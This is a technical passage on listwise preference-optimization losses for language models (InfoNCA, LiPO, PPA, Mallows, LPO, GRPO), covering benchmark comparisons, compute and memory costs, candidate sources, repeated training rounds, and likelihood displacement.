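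|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 75.4 | 58.6 | 73.2 | 28.9 |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| Plackett-Luce | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about one point either way, so with PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ's lead over DPO is clear on dialogue but not on summaries. Liu and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate under the training reward model, which biases the win rates in the reward-model columns upward for every method.

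The softmax loss trails badly. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the dense labels, since in search ranking the loss works best when few items are relevant. The result is only weak evidence about InfoNCA, because Liu and colleagues' version divides each label by the sum of the labels instead of applying a softmax to the rewards. If the eight labels run evenly from 0.2 to 0.8, the target shares run only from 0.05 to 0.20. At $b = 0.05$ the loss stops widening the gap between the best and worst log-ratios once it reaches 28, while the hard-label losses never stop widening it. The softmax policy may therefore have moved less from the reference model, but the win rates are reported without the KL measurements needed to check this.

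Human raters chose LiPO-λ's summary as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for Plackett-Luce. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, its share fell to 27%, against 25% for DPO and 19% for Plackett-Luce. On OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people had ranked three responses per prompt, win rates for the three losses ranged from 23.5% to 27.1%. With only 155 prompts in that test, the standard error was about 3.5 points, roughly the gap between the highest and lowest win rates.

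Zhao and colleagues report results for different list sizes. They combined the four UltraFeedback responses with five from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and scored all nine with a reward model called ArmoRM. Each training list holds the two best, the two worst and four drawn at random from the rest. They trained the half-billion-parameter Qwen2-0.5B and measured its win rate against its reference model on 1,968 held-out prompts. The table shows win rates for DPO on all pairs, judged by ArmoRM and by a separate reward model that compares two answers directly.

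| List size | $b=0.1$, separate model | $b=0.1$, ArmoRM | $b=0.05$, separate model | $b=0.05$, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.8 | 56.9 | 57.2 | 54.0 |
| 4 | 63.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 | 58.5 |
| 6 | 63.0 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 57.9 |
| 8 | 63.8 | 60.5 | 62.1 | 58.4 |

Increasing the number of responses from two to four adds between 2.5 and 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.1 for each entry. Increasing it from four to eight makes no measurable difference. The scores at list size two are identical to those of a run that uses only the best and worst responses in the list. The size-two baseline therefore already benefited from a reward model choosing among all the candidates, and the gain at size four comes from training on more of them.

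Evaluation on AlpacaEval by GPT-4 Turbo, an outside judge, did not confirm the gain. Training on the best-and-worst pair won 58.0% of comparisons, DPO on all pairs of eight responses won 57.2%, and Plackett-Luce on the same eight won 57.1%. Permutative Preference Alignment (PPA), which trains on the ranking metric NDCG, won 61.6%, about two standard errors above the pair. Zhao and colleagues report that PPA leads the other methods on lists longer than four and keeps improving with length. Restricting its metric to the top four positions in a list of eight gave about the same result as using a list of four.

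With Llama 3.1 8B, the AlpacaEval win rate was 61.3% for PPA and 59.6% for all-pairs DPO. Human raters preferred PPA to DPO in 55% of comparisons and to LiPO-λ in 54%, but with 100 comparisons per matchup, the standard error is five percentage points. With Mistral-7B, PPA won fewer comparisons against the reference model than all-pairs DPO or Plackett-Luce, but it beat both in direct comparisons. Most of these experiments use win rates against a common opponent, which can rank methods differently from direct comparison.

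### Longer answers and the raw win rate

Tang and Feng (2025) separate the labeller from the judge more cleanly. They sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a Skywork reward model and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts. The length-controlled column adjusts the AlpacaEval win rate for answer length.

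| Loss | $K$ | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 2 | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 |
| Softmax, best response only | 5 | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 5 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Mallows, best against worst | 2 | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| Mallows, best response only | 3 | 40.3 | 50.5 | 36.3 |
| Mallows, best response only | 5 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
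| Mallows, top two | 5 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |

The softmax loss on the best of five responses is InfoNCA with a hard label, so comparing it with DPO directly tests the effect of $K$. The raw win rate rises by almost eight points, which is more than three standard errors, while the length-controlled win rate does not change. The standard errors are about 1.7 points for the raw win rates and 0.3 for the length-controlled ones. The most likely reason for the difference is that training on five responses made the answers longer and the judge favored longer answers. Arena-Hard rises by three points, and the win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts rises from 62.4% to 64.6%, so quality may also have improved slightly.

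Under the Mallows loss, $K$ has even less effect. Going from two responses to five adds 2.5 points to the raw win rate, about one standard error of the difference, and nothing to the other two columns. Going from two responses to three lowers Arena-Hard slightly and raises the raw win rate by an amount within the noise, though Tang and Feng describe the gain as significant. Replacing DPO with the Mallows loss while keeping two responses raised the raw win rate by 8.5 points, more than three times the gain from the extra responses.

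The length-controlled win rate also depended on how much of the ranking the loss used. With five responses, it was 39.2% with only the best response identified, 42.0% with the top two ranked, 41.1% with the top three and 39.9% with the full ranking. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower-ranked responses are harder to order and add noise, and they recommend moderately small sets of responses with only the top few ranked.

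### Making pairs out of a list

Someone whose training library accepts only pairs can still use longer lists of responses by converting them to pairs, but the evidence on whether this helps conflicts. Zhao and colleagues found that training on all pairs beat training on a single pair when reward models judged the results, and Liu and colleagues found that it beat sampling one pair at a time. Chen and colleagues found no gain from using all six pairs. When Tang and Feng trained DPO on the pairs implied by a top-two ranking of five responses, the length-controlled win rate fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, and the win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts fell from 62.4% to 52.0%.

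Some of this harm probably comes from pairs of responses that are close in quality. Ranking the top two of five responses implies seven pairs, which are on average 2.3 places apart, while the best and worst responses are four places apart. DPO gives a pair the same hard label whether the difference in quality is small or large, so a good second-place response serves as a negative example when paired with the winner.

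The number of updates could also explain the apparent effect of extra responses. Zhao and colleagues average the loss over all the pairs in a list and take one step, so adding pairs does not lengthen the run. If the seven pairs from a list enter the dataset as separate examples, one pass takes seven times as many steps, and at the same learning rate the policy can drift much further from the reference model. Averaging the loss within each prompt and comparing methods at equal KL divergence would help separate the effect of extra responses from that of extra updates.

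### What else grows with K

These ablations keep the number of prompts fixed as $K$ grows, so a run with four responses per prompt trains on about twice as much text as a run with two. The extra text may improve the model whatever loss is used. The run with four responses also needs twice as many responses scored. A developer with plenty of prompts and a budget of 256,000 scored responses could use 64,000 prompts with four responses each or 128,000 prompts with two. The ablations do not show which is better, because they add responses without reducing the number of prompts.

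The judge can also favour the method that best fits its own labels. GPT-4 scored the UltraFeedback responses and then judged both benchmarks. Chen and colleagues chose the same model for both so that the evaluation would measure the reward they trained on. Their results therefore show that extra responses help a model learn GPT-4's preferences. The human comparisons test whether people agree. InfoNCA won 56.9% of these against DPO, but MT-bench has 80 questions with two turns each, so with one rating per answer the standard error would be about four points.

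InfoNCA's KL divergence from the reference model was 0.47, against 0.53 for DPO, so its advantage does not come from moving further away from that model. Tuning may still have helped it, because Chen and colleagues tested 40 combinations of $\tau$ and $b$ on MT-bench for their own losses but only five settings each for KTO and IPO. If they took the default settings from that grid, the reported score is partly a result of selecting the highest of many noisy scores.

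### Why the forward loss got worse at eight

In the film-review experiment of Ji and colleagues, the same forward loss performed worse at $K=8$ than at $K=4$. Both groups found that it improves from two responses to four, the range they both tested. Their results conflict only if InfoNCA's trend is extended beyond four responses, where Chen and colleagues have no data.

Hard labels could explain that decline and are also compatible with InfoNCA's gains. A one-hot label lowers the probability of one of the two responses above the median at $K=4$, and three of the four at $K=8$. This does the most harm when all candidates come from one model and are of similar quality. The four UltraFeedback responses come from different language models, so their quality probably varies more and lowering the losers does less damage. Mean-seeking, the explanation Ji and colleagues prefer, fits their curves as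 well as hard labels do.

The two groups also measured different things. Ji and colleagues compared rewards at equal KL divergence, while the InfoNCA table compares scores after one pass with the same settings. The initial gradient raising the winning response is 0.75 with four responses and 0.5 with two, and with four the loss also acts on three other responses instead of one. If a larger $K$ mainly moves the policy further along the same curve of reward against KL divergence, the benchmark scores will improve even though the reward available at each KL divergence stays the same.

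### The cost of more responses

Scoring each response separately takes $K$ evaluations, while comparing every pair takes $K(K-1)/2$.

| $K$ | Separate scores | Pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 |

Each comparison also requires the judge to read two responses, so at $K=8$ a pairwise judge reads 56 responses where a scoring model reads eight. The number of comparisons grows quadratically with $K$. Liu and colleagues compared every pair to produce their labels, and they suggest recovering the order from a subset of the comparisons. The labeling happens only once, before training. Generating the $K$ responses together takes less compute than making $K$ separate requests, because the model processes the shared prompt only once.

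During training, every prompt needs $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes through the policy. Tang and Feng found that training time rose roughly in proportion to $K$, regardless of how much of the ranking the loss used. Computing the loss itself adds negligible time. Zhao and colleagues run 50 rounds of rescaling on an 8-by-8 matrix for each prompt and report no significant difference in training time from pairwise losses on the same lists.

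Memory is often the tighter limit. The gradient for each response depends on all $K$ log-probabilities, so the simplest implementation holds the intermediate results of all $K$ passes at once. For 7-billion-parameter models, Zhao and colleagues put one prompt with its eight responses on each of 16 GPUs with 32 GB of memory, and accumulated gradients over eight rounds to reach a batch of 128 prompts.

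A trainer can avoid most of this because the loss depends on the policy only through the $K$ log-probabilities, and its gradient with respect to each one has a closed form. The code below first computes the weights without storing anything for backpropagation, then processes one response at a time.

```
# First pass, no gradients stored
pol[i] = sum of token log-probabilities of y[i], for every i
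p      = softmax(r / tau)
q      = softmax(b * (pol - ref))
w[i]   = b * (q[i] - p[i])          # forward loss

# Second pass, one response at a time
for i in 1..K:
    lp = sum of token log-probabilities of y[i]
    backpropagate w[i] * lp         # gradients add up
```

For the reverse loss, only the line for `w[i]` changes, to $b\,q_i$ times (the response's error minus the average error). The result is the exact gradient of the full loss if the two passes give the same log-probabilities, which requires turning off dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). Peak memory no longer grows with $K$. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the extra forward pass adds roughly a third to the total.

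## Choosing where the responses come from

A trainer can take the candidate responses from the reference model, from other models, or from the policy itself as it trains. The loss function hardly changes, but the source determines which of the policy's mistakes the loss can correct and, if the trainer samples repeatedly, how far the policy ends up from the reference model.

### Candidates from other models

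The limit theorems for EXO and for the forward loss assume that every candidate comes from the reference model $\mu$. Chen and colleagues state InfoNCA's theorem for such candidates too, but they train on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of other models. To see what changes, let the candidates come from any distribution $\rho$ and write $w(y) = (\pi_\theta(y|x)/\mu(y|x))^b$. Over many draws, the average of $w$ tends to $W = \sum_y \rho(y|x)\,w(y)$, and the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ tends to $Z_\rho = \sum_y\rho(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. Putting both into the earlier proof gives

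$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reverse}} \to \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\theta\,\|\,\rho_*), \qquad \rho_\theta = \frac{\rho\,w}{W}, \qquad \rho_* = \frac{\rho\,e^{r/\tau}}{Z_\rho},$$

and the forward loss tends to $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_*\|\rho_\theta)$.

If $\rho = \mu$ and $b = 1$, then $\rho_\theta$ is the policy and $\rho_*$ is the target policy. For any other source, both are reweighted versions of $\rho$. The divergence is zero when $w$ is proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$ on every response that $\rho$ can produce, which gives $\pi_\theta \propto \mu\,e^{r/(\tau b)}$ as before. A policy that can represent any distribution therefore has the same optimum on those responses, but the divergence does not constrain the probabilities that the policy gives to other responses.

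The source of the responses matters when the policy can't fit the target exactly. With $b = 1$, $\rho_\theta$ is proportional to $(\rho/\mu)\,\pi_\theta$, so the loss gives extra weight to responses that the pool produces more often than the reference model does. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 0 and 4, and the policy can't raise the probability of C without also raising that of B. Suppose a pool of models produces the three equally often. The table gives, in percent, the policy that minimizes the forward loss with unlimited candidates.

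| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0 | 39.0 | 1.0 |
| Target policy | 39.1 | 25.4 | 35.5 |
| Candidates from the reference model | 16.1 | 71.4 | 12.5 |
| Candidates from the pool | 4.9 | 63.1 | 31.9 |

With the pool, the policy learns much more about C, the good answer that the reference model rarely writes. The forward KL from the target to the policy is still higher, at 0.62 against 0.46, because the loss no longer minimizes it. The terms mean-seeking and mode-seeking now describe how $\rho_\theta$ fits $\rho_*$, and are of little use for predicting the answers that users will see.

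NCA, which evaluates each response separately, is more sensitive to where the responses come from because its optimum contains the normalizer. With many candidates from $\rho$ and $b = 1$, the loss is smallest at $\pi_\theta = \mu\,e^{r/\tau}/Z_\rho$, and these values sum to one only if $Z_\rho = Z$. In the two-response example (reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, rewards 0 and 2, $\tau = 1$), $Z = 1.64$, but $Z_\rho = 4.19$ if the candidates contain both responses equally often. The values at NCA's optimum then sum to 0.39, so no policy can reach it.

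### Bringing the reference model closer to the data

Ji and colleagues narrow the gap by changing the reference model $\mu$. They fine-tune it on example answers from the same domain as the preference data or, if there are none, on the preferred responses in that data, as DPO does. This makes the candidates more typical of $\mu$, but it also changes the target policy, which depends on $\mu$.

Fine-tuning the reference model on preferred responses counts part of the preference twice. Suppose the pool produces two answers equally often and 73% of people prefer the first, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. Half of random pairs contain both answers, so the first makes up $0.25 + 0.5 \times 0.73 \approx 0.61$ of the preferred responses. A reference model fitted to these responses already favours the first answer by 1.6 to 1. At $\beta = 1$ the target multiplies these odds by $e$, which gives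 4.3 to 1. With a reference model fitted to all the responses, the target odds would be 2.7 to 1.

One could instead put $\rho$ in the denominator of the log-ratio. The theorems would then apply exactly, with a target of $\rho\,e^{r/\beta}$. This requires the probability of each text under the model that generated it, which companies often don't publish. It also trains the policy to imitate the pool.

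### Sampling and scoring at one temperature

Even candidates from the reference model come from the wrong distribution if the trainer samples them at a temperature of 0.8, as Ji and colleagues do, but scores them at a temperature of 1. The mismatch can be large. Suppose that at every step of a 200-token response, the reference model gives probability 0.9 to a likely token and 0.1 to an unlikely one. A typical sample at temperature 1 contains about 20 unlikely tokens. At 0.8, the odds of the likely token rise from 9 to $9^{1.25} \approx 15.6$, so a typical sample contains about 12 unlikely tokens.

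At the lower temperature, replacing one unlikely token with a likely one raises a response's probability by an extra factor of $9^{0.25} \approx 1.73$, and eight replacements raise it by an extra factor of 81. Scoring these samples at temperature 1 therefore makes the ratio of the source $\rho$ to $\mu$ differ by a factor of 81 between two ordinary responses.

If the responses are sampled at temperature 0.8, the developer should divide the logits by 0.8 when computing both `ref` and `pol`. The theorems then hold for the two models at that temperature, so the developer should also deploy the policy at 0.8. With sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens, such as nucleus sampling, the source no longer covers every response, and changing the temperature doesn't fix this.

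### What old candidates cannot show

If the candidates are fixed before training, the policy can drift to responses outside that set. Suppose every ordinary answer to a prompt has reward 0, and a garbled answer G has reward −5 and probability $10^{-6}$ under the reference model. During training, a change to the shared weights raises the policy's probability of G to 0.5 and halves the probability of every other answer.

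At $\beta = 1$, the full reverse KL is now about 8.7, nearly all of it from G. The loss on four ordinary candidates is zero, because all four rewards are equal and all four log-ratios have fallen by $\log 2$, which the softmax cancels. This is consistent with EXO's theorem, since with enough candidates G would appear and get a weight of $\pi_\theta/\mu = 500{,}000$. But even 64,000 such prompts with four candidates each would contain no G 77% of the time.

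Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses, so it should penalize this kind of error most heavily. Four fresh samples from the policy would include G 94% of the time. If one of the four is G, the first reverse gradient at $\tau = 1$ pushes G's log-probability down with weight 0.94, compared with 0.25 for the forward gradient.

Fresh samples also need a matching denominator. Call the policy that generated them $\pi_t$, and measure the log-ratio as $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$. To keep the original target $\mu\,e^{r/\beta}$, the reward softmax must then use

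$$\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log\frac{\pi_t(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

in place of $r/\beta$. The second term subtracts what the policy has already gained. Most on-policy softmax methods drop it, which makes the latest policy the new reference model.

### Listwise policy optimization

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, developed a method of this kind (LPO) for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right. Let $\pi_b$ be the policy that generated the $K$ responses and $\pi_t$ the policy just before the update. With $s_k = \log(\pi_t(y_k|x)/\pi_b(y_k|x))$ and $P_t = \mathrm{softmax}(s)$, they look for the weights $w$ on the $K$ responses that maximize

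$$\sum_{k=1}^K w_k R_k - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,P_t).$$

This is a proximal objective, meaning that it rewards improvement and charges for distance from the current policy. It has the same form as penalized reward, with $K$ responses in place of all texts, so the same algebra turns it into $-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(w\|w^*)$ plus a constant, where

$$w^*_k = \frac{e^{R_k/\tau + s_k}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau + s_j}}.$$

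Training then projects the policy softmax onto $w^*$ by minimizing a divergence, either forward or reverse KL.

The offset $s_k$ makes the step start from the current policy. Suppose a correct response has reward 1, a wrong one has reward 0, and $\tau = 1$. If, since the responses were sampled, the policy has raised the correct one's log-ratio by 0.5 more than the wrong one's, the correct response's target share is $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$. Without the offset it would be $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, and the policy would already have taken half of the step.

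Qu and colleagues sample new responses from the current policy at each iteration, so the offset is zero and the target is an ordinary reward softmax. The forward version is then InfoNCA's loss with $b = 1$ and the latest policy as the reference model. The offset would matter if they reused old samples, which they leave to future work. They expect very old samples to give extreme probability ratios that destabilize training.

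An exact projection provably raises the average reward of a response picked from the group by policy softmax. In the two-response case, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The guarantee covers only the sampled responses, so a policy that had also moved half its probability to the unsampled response G would still satisfy it. Sampling again in the next iteration corrects this.

Qu and colleagues also depart from the theory by averaging log-probabilities over tokens. As in PRO, an exact match would then make the total log-ratio proportional to length. For two 1,000-token responses, a reward gap of 1 at $\tau = 0.5$ would require their total log-ratios to differ by 2,000. Training never gets close, because the method stops updating any token whose probability has changed by more than about 20% since sampling.

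### The link to group-based policy gradients

The usual method for this setting is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which weights each response's gradient by its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The reverse KL loss has the same first gradient, $(R_k - \bar R)/(\tau K)$, if $\tau$ equals the standard deviation. Qu and colleagues use this to interpret other methods as the same projection at other temperatures. Dr.GRPO, which skips the division, has $\tau = 1$, and MaxRL, which divides by the mean reward, has $\tau$ equal to the mean.

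The gradients of reverse LPO and GRPO are equal only while the policy being trained is the one that generated the samples. With one update per batch of samples, their training curves were practically indistinguishable.

Forward KL gives a different update even at that point, but with right-or-wrong rewards it differs from reverse KL only in how much weight each prompt gets. Under both, all correct responses to a prompt get the same push, all wrong ones share another, and the pushes sum to zero, so the prompt's responses move in the same direction. The table shows the total upward push on the correct responses, out of eight, at GRPO's temperature.

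| Correct responses | Reverse KL, GRPO | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

GRPO gives a prompt solved once in eight tries the same weight as one solved seven times, while forward KL gives the harder prompt about five times as much weight. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) finds a similar effect for a broad family of divergences. As the temperature goes to zero, most of them only reweight prompts by success rate, favouring those the policy rarely solves, while reverse KL weights all prompts equally.

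### LPO's results

Qu and colleagues compared both versions of LPO with three baselines, GRPO, Dr.GRPO and MaxRL, on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics, programming and geometry, with eight responses per prompt. Each version used the same temperature as its baseline, so only the projection differed. Judging by the training curves, each version had higher average accuracy than its baseline in 13 of 15 comparisons. The forward version solved a larger share of problems at least once in $k$ attempts in all 15 comparisons, and the reverse version did so in 11.

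The next table gives the final results in percent for two Qwen3 models trained on mathematics, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Method | 1.7B, average accuracy | 1.7B, solved in $k$ | 8B, average accuracy | 8B, solved in $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.5 | 42.1 | 47.6 | 54.5 |
| Forward LPO | 35.3 | 46.1 | 50.3 | 58.3 |
| Reverse LPO | 35.0 | 42.3 | 48.7 | 56.5 |
| Dr.GRPO | 32.2 | 42.2 | 49.1 | 60.4 |
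| Forward LPO | 33.4 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 59.4 |
| Reverse LPO | 32.9 | 43.9 | 47.7 | 56.9 |
| MaxRL | 32.4 | 42.8 | 48.6 | 58.2 |
| Forward LPO | 35.0 | 45.6 | 50.5 | 63.1 |
| Reverse LPO | 33.6 | 45.0 | 50.6 | 60.3 |

The forward version did best overall, which agrees with the online runs of Sun and colleagues. But the sizes of the gains are hard to trust, because the results have no error bars and two of the six benchmarks are contests with 30 problems each. The main runs made only two updates per batch of samples, so the samples were at most one update old. Reverse LPO should then have been nearly identical to GRPO, so part of its 2.5-point gain in average accuracy on the smaller model is probably noise.

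The weighting of prompts could explain why the forward version outperforms GRPO, but not why it outperforms MaxRL, since MaxRL's temperature already gives hard prompts more weight. When one response in eight is correct, MaxRL and forward KL at MaxRL's temperature both weight the update by about 0.87.

At a larger scale, with a 14-billion-parameter model and 53,000 problems, forward LPO took 70 steps to reach the best score GRPO achieved in 200. Reverse LPO only matched GRPO's average accuracy. In an ablation, Qu and colleagues kept the target but removed the policy softmax, leaving reward-weighted likelihood, and performance dropped severely. Without the softmax, every gradient raises the probability of the sampled responses, including the bad ones.

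### Raw probabilities in place of log-ratios

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) uses a similar target but defines the policy softmax on $\log\pi_\theta$ without subtracting the sampler's log-probability. The target is $q_i \propto p_i^{\text{old}}\,e^{u_i}$, where $p^{\text{old}}$ is the same softmax under the sampling policy and $u_i$ is the reward standardized within the group. Training fits the policy to $q$ by minimizing cross-entropy, which is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL.

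Using raw log-probabilities in the softmax gives the same optimum as using log-ratios, because the sampler's probabilities move into the target. The loss differs, though, because a response that the policy writes often counts both when sampling draws it and when the softmax weights it. For long texts, this can make the gradient nearly vanish. If a better response has log-probability −120 and a worse one −100, the better one's share is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Multiplying its odds by $e^2$ still leaves a target near $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$, so the gradient is almost zero. With log-ratios, both shares would start at one half if the policy started out identical to the sampler.

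Kaddour tested the method with small transformers that had to reverse up to ten tokens and were rewarded only if the whole answer was right. With eight samples per prompt, the method got 7.4% of ten-token sequences wrong, compared with 50.4% for GRPO. Removing $p^{\text{old}}$ from the target, so that it ignored how likely each response already was, raised the error above 99%. This is the on-policy version of leaving the reference model out of the log-ratio. Replacing the target with an ordinary policy gradient on the same samples and scores also gave an error above 99%.

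### Repeated rounds add up

When each round takes the latest policy as its reference model, the tilts toward reward accumulate. If every round reaches its optimum at total temperature $\beta$, then

$$\pi_1 \propto \mu\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \mu\,e^{2r/\beta},$$

so two rounds at $\beta$ give the same policy as one round at $\beta/2$. After $T$ rounds, the effective temperature is $\beta/T$. In the example with reference probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of the better response grows as follows at $\beta = 1$.

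| Rounds | Equivalent single $\beta$ | Probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 85.8% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 97.8% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 99.96% |

Qu and colleagues prove this accumulation for exact updates and consider it an advantage, because the average reward converges to the highest possible value. This makes sense when a program can check answers reliably. With a learned reward model, the same convergence is the distribution collapse that the KL penalty was meant to prevent, and it happens however large $\beta$ is in any one round. In practice, each round stops before reaching its optimum, so the policy accumulates less tilt than the formula implies, but no term keeps it near the original model.

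The accumulation stops if the reward softmax keeps $\mu$ by subtracting the policy's log-ratio to $\mu$ from each reward. In the example, the log-ratios after one round are −0.49 and 1.51. Subtracting them from the rewards of 0 and 2 leaves 0.49 for both responses, so the reward softmax is uniform and a second round does not change the policy.

A trainer can also replace one round at $\beta$ with $T$ rounds at $T\beta$, resetting the reference model to the current model between rounds. This helps when good answers are rare. In the earlier example with 1% good answers, one round at $\beta = 1$ has a target of 60% good answers, but only 4% of four-response sets contain one. A first round at $\beta = 2$ has a target of 11%. If the model reaches that target, 37% of the next sets contain a good answer, and a second round at $\beta = 2$ has the same 60% target. The first round still has to learn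 from the 4% of sets that contain a good answer, and the trainer has to generate and score new responses for each round.

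## Falling likelihoods during training

Often the first worrying sign in a training run is that the loss improves while the log-probability of every candidate falls, including the best one. Chen and colleagues saw this with both DPO and InfoNCA. In the *DPO-Shift* (2025) experiments, the average log-probability of preferred and rejected responses also fell on a held-out test set.

In *ACPO* (2026), a study of vision-language models, the training curves for DPO show the scaled log-ratio of the preferred response rising briefly, then declining to about 2, while that of the rejected response drops to about −25. The loss depends only on the gap between them, which has grown to about 27. The preferred response is still more likely than under the reference model because its log-ratio is positive, so this fall from the peak is less serious than a fall below zero.

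### A shift that leaves the loss unchanged

Adding the same number to every log-ratio changes neither softmax, which is why the normalizer cancelled earlier. In the four-response example, subtracting 5 from log-ratios that match the rewards leaves the forward and reverse losses at zero but makes each response $e^5 \approx 148$ times less likely. Each loss's gradients on the four log-ratios always sum to zero, so neither loss penalizes a common shift.

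This invariance allows a shift in either direction and does not explain why likelihoods usually go down. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If the candidates come from the reference model, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

which is negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference model at all.

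Training may have to lower the likelihood of even the best candidate in a set. Under the target policy, the log-ratio is $r/\beta - \log Z$, which is negative whenever $e^{r/\beta}$ is below $Z$. In the earlier example with 1% good answers, the target policy makes every bad answer about 2.5 times less likely. Many sets contain only bad answers, and in those sets the likelihoods of all four candidates should fall.

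Likelihoods also fall because of the optimization. A log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that DPO can keep reducing its loss just by lowering the likelihood of the rejected response, even if the likelihood of the preferred one does not rise.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. That penalty sums $\mu f(\pi_\theta/\mu)$ with $f(t) = t\log t$, which is smallest at $t = 1/e$, so the penalty is lowest when each of these responses has fallen to $1/e$ of its reference probability. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every response in it, the optimum gives each response in the dataset at most $1/e$ of its reference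 probability. The theorem concerns the optimum and does not predict how far probabilities fall in a real training run.

How much a fall in log-probability matters depends on the length of the response. A drop of 5 in the log-probability of a 200-token response makes each token only about 2.5% less likely on average.

### Where the lost probability goes

Probabilities sum to one, so any total probability the candidates lose goes to responses that were not scored. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They describe it as benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

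In one experiment, training models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers lowered the preferred token's probability by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that became more likely included "Yes", the opposite answer.

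The second result follows from how a model computes token probabilities. Each token has a vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the model's hidden state. Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at 1. Training to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, which is $+1$. The table shows the hidden state moving by 2, with the token vectors held fixed.

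| Token | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −4 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| No | −2 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Yes | +2 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 8.5 to 63, so the DPO loss has fallen, but the most likely answer is now "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden states. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. The score is $\langle H^+, H^-\rangle - \|H^+\|^2$, and a high score predicts that training on the pair will lower the preferred response's likelihood. Because the score uses sums, a rejected response that is similar to the preferred one but longer gets a high score. The score is defined for pairs, but with $K$ candidates it could be computed between the best response and each of the others.

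Falling likelihoods can make a model less safe. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented this drop and worked better than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also attributes falling likelihoods to similarity, but as a problem of large datasets. In its illustration, training on one pair barely changes the probability of other responses, and the probabilities of many preferred responses fall only when updates for related responses interfere. The single-prompt experiments show that likelihoods can fall without interference between prompts.

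Correct answers can also lose likelihood in group-based reinforcement learning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that they often become less likely, or barely more likely, under GRPO and its variants, even though GRPO draws fresh samples as it trains.

### NCA: judging one response at a time

Chen and colleagues designed NCA to remove the free shift. Imagine a single response that comes with equal chance from the target policy or from the reference model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from the target is

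$$\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x) + \mu(y|x)} = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau} - \log Z(x)\right).$$

The policy's own estimate of this probability is $\sigma(a(y))$, where $a(y)$ is $b$ times the log-ratio. Training fits the estimate by maximum likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[\log\sigma(a(y))] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}[\log\sigma(-a(y))].$$

Reweighting samples from $\mu$ and estimating $Z$ from the $K$ candidates, as for InfoNCA, gives the NCA loss stated earlier:

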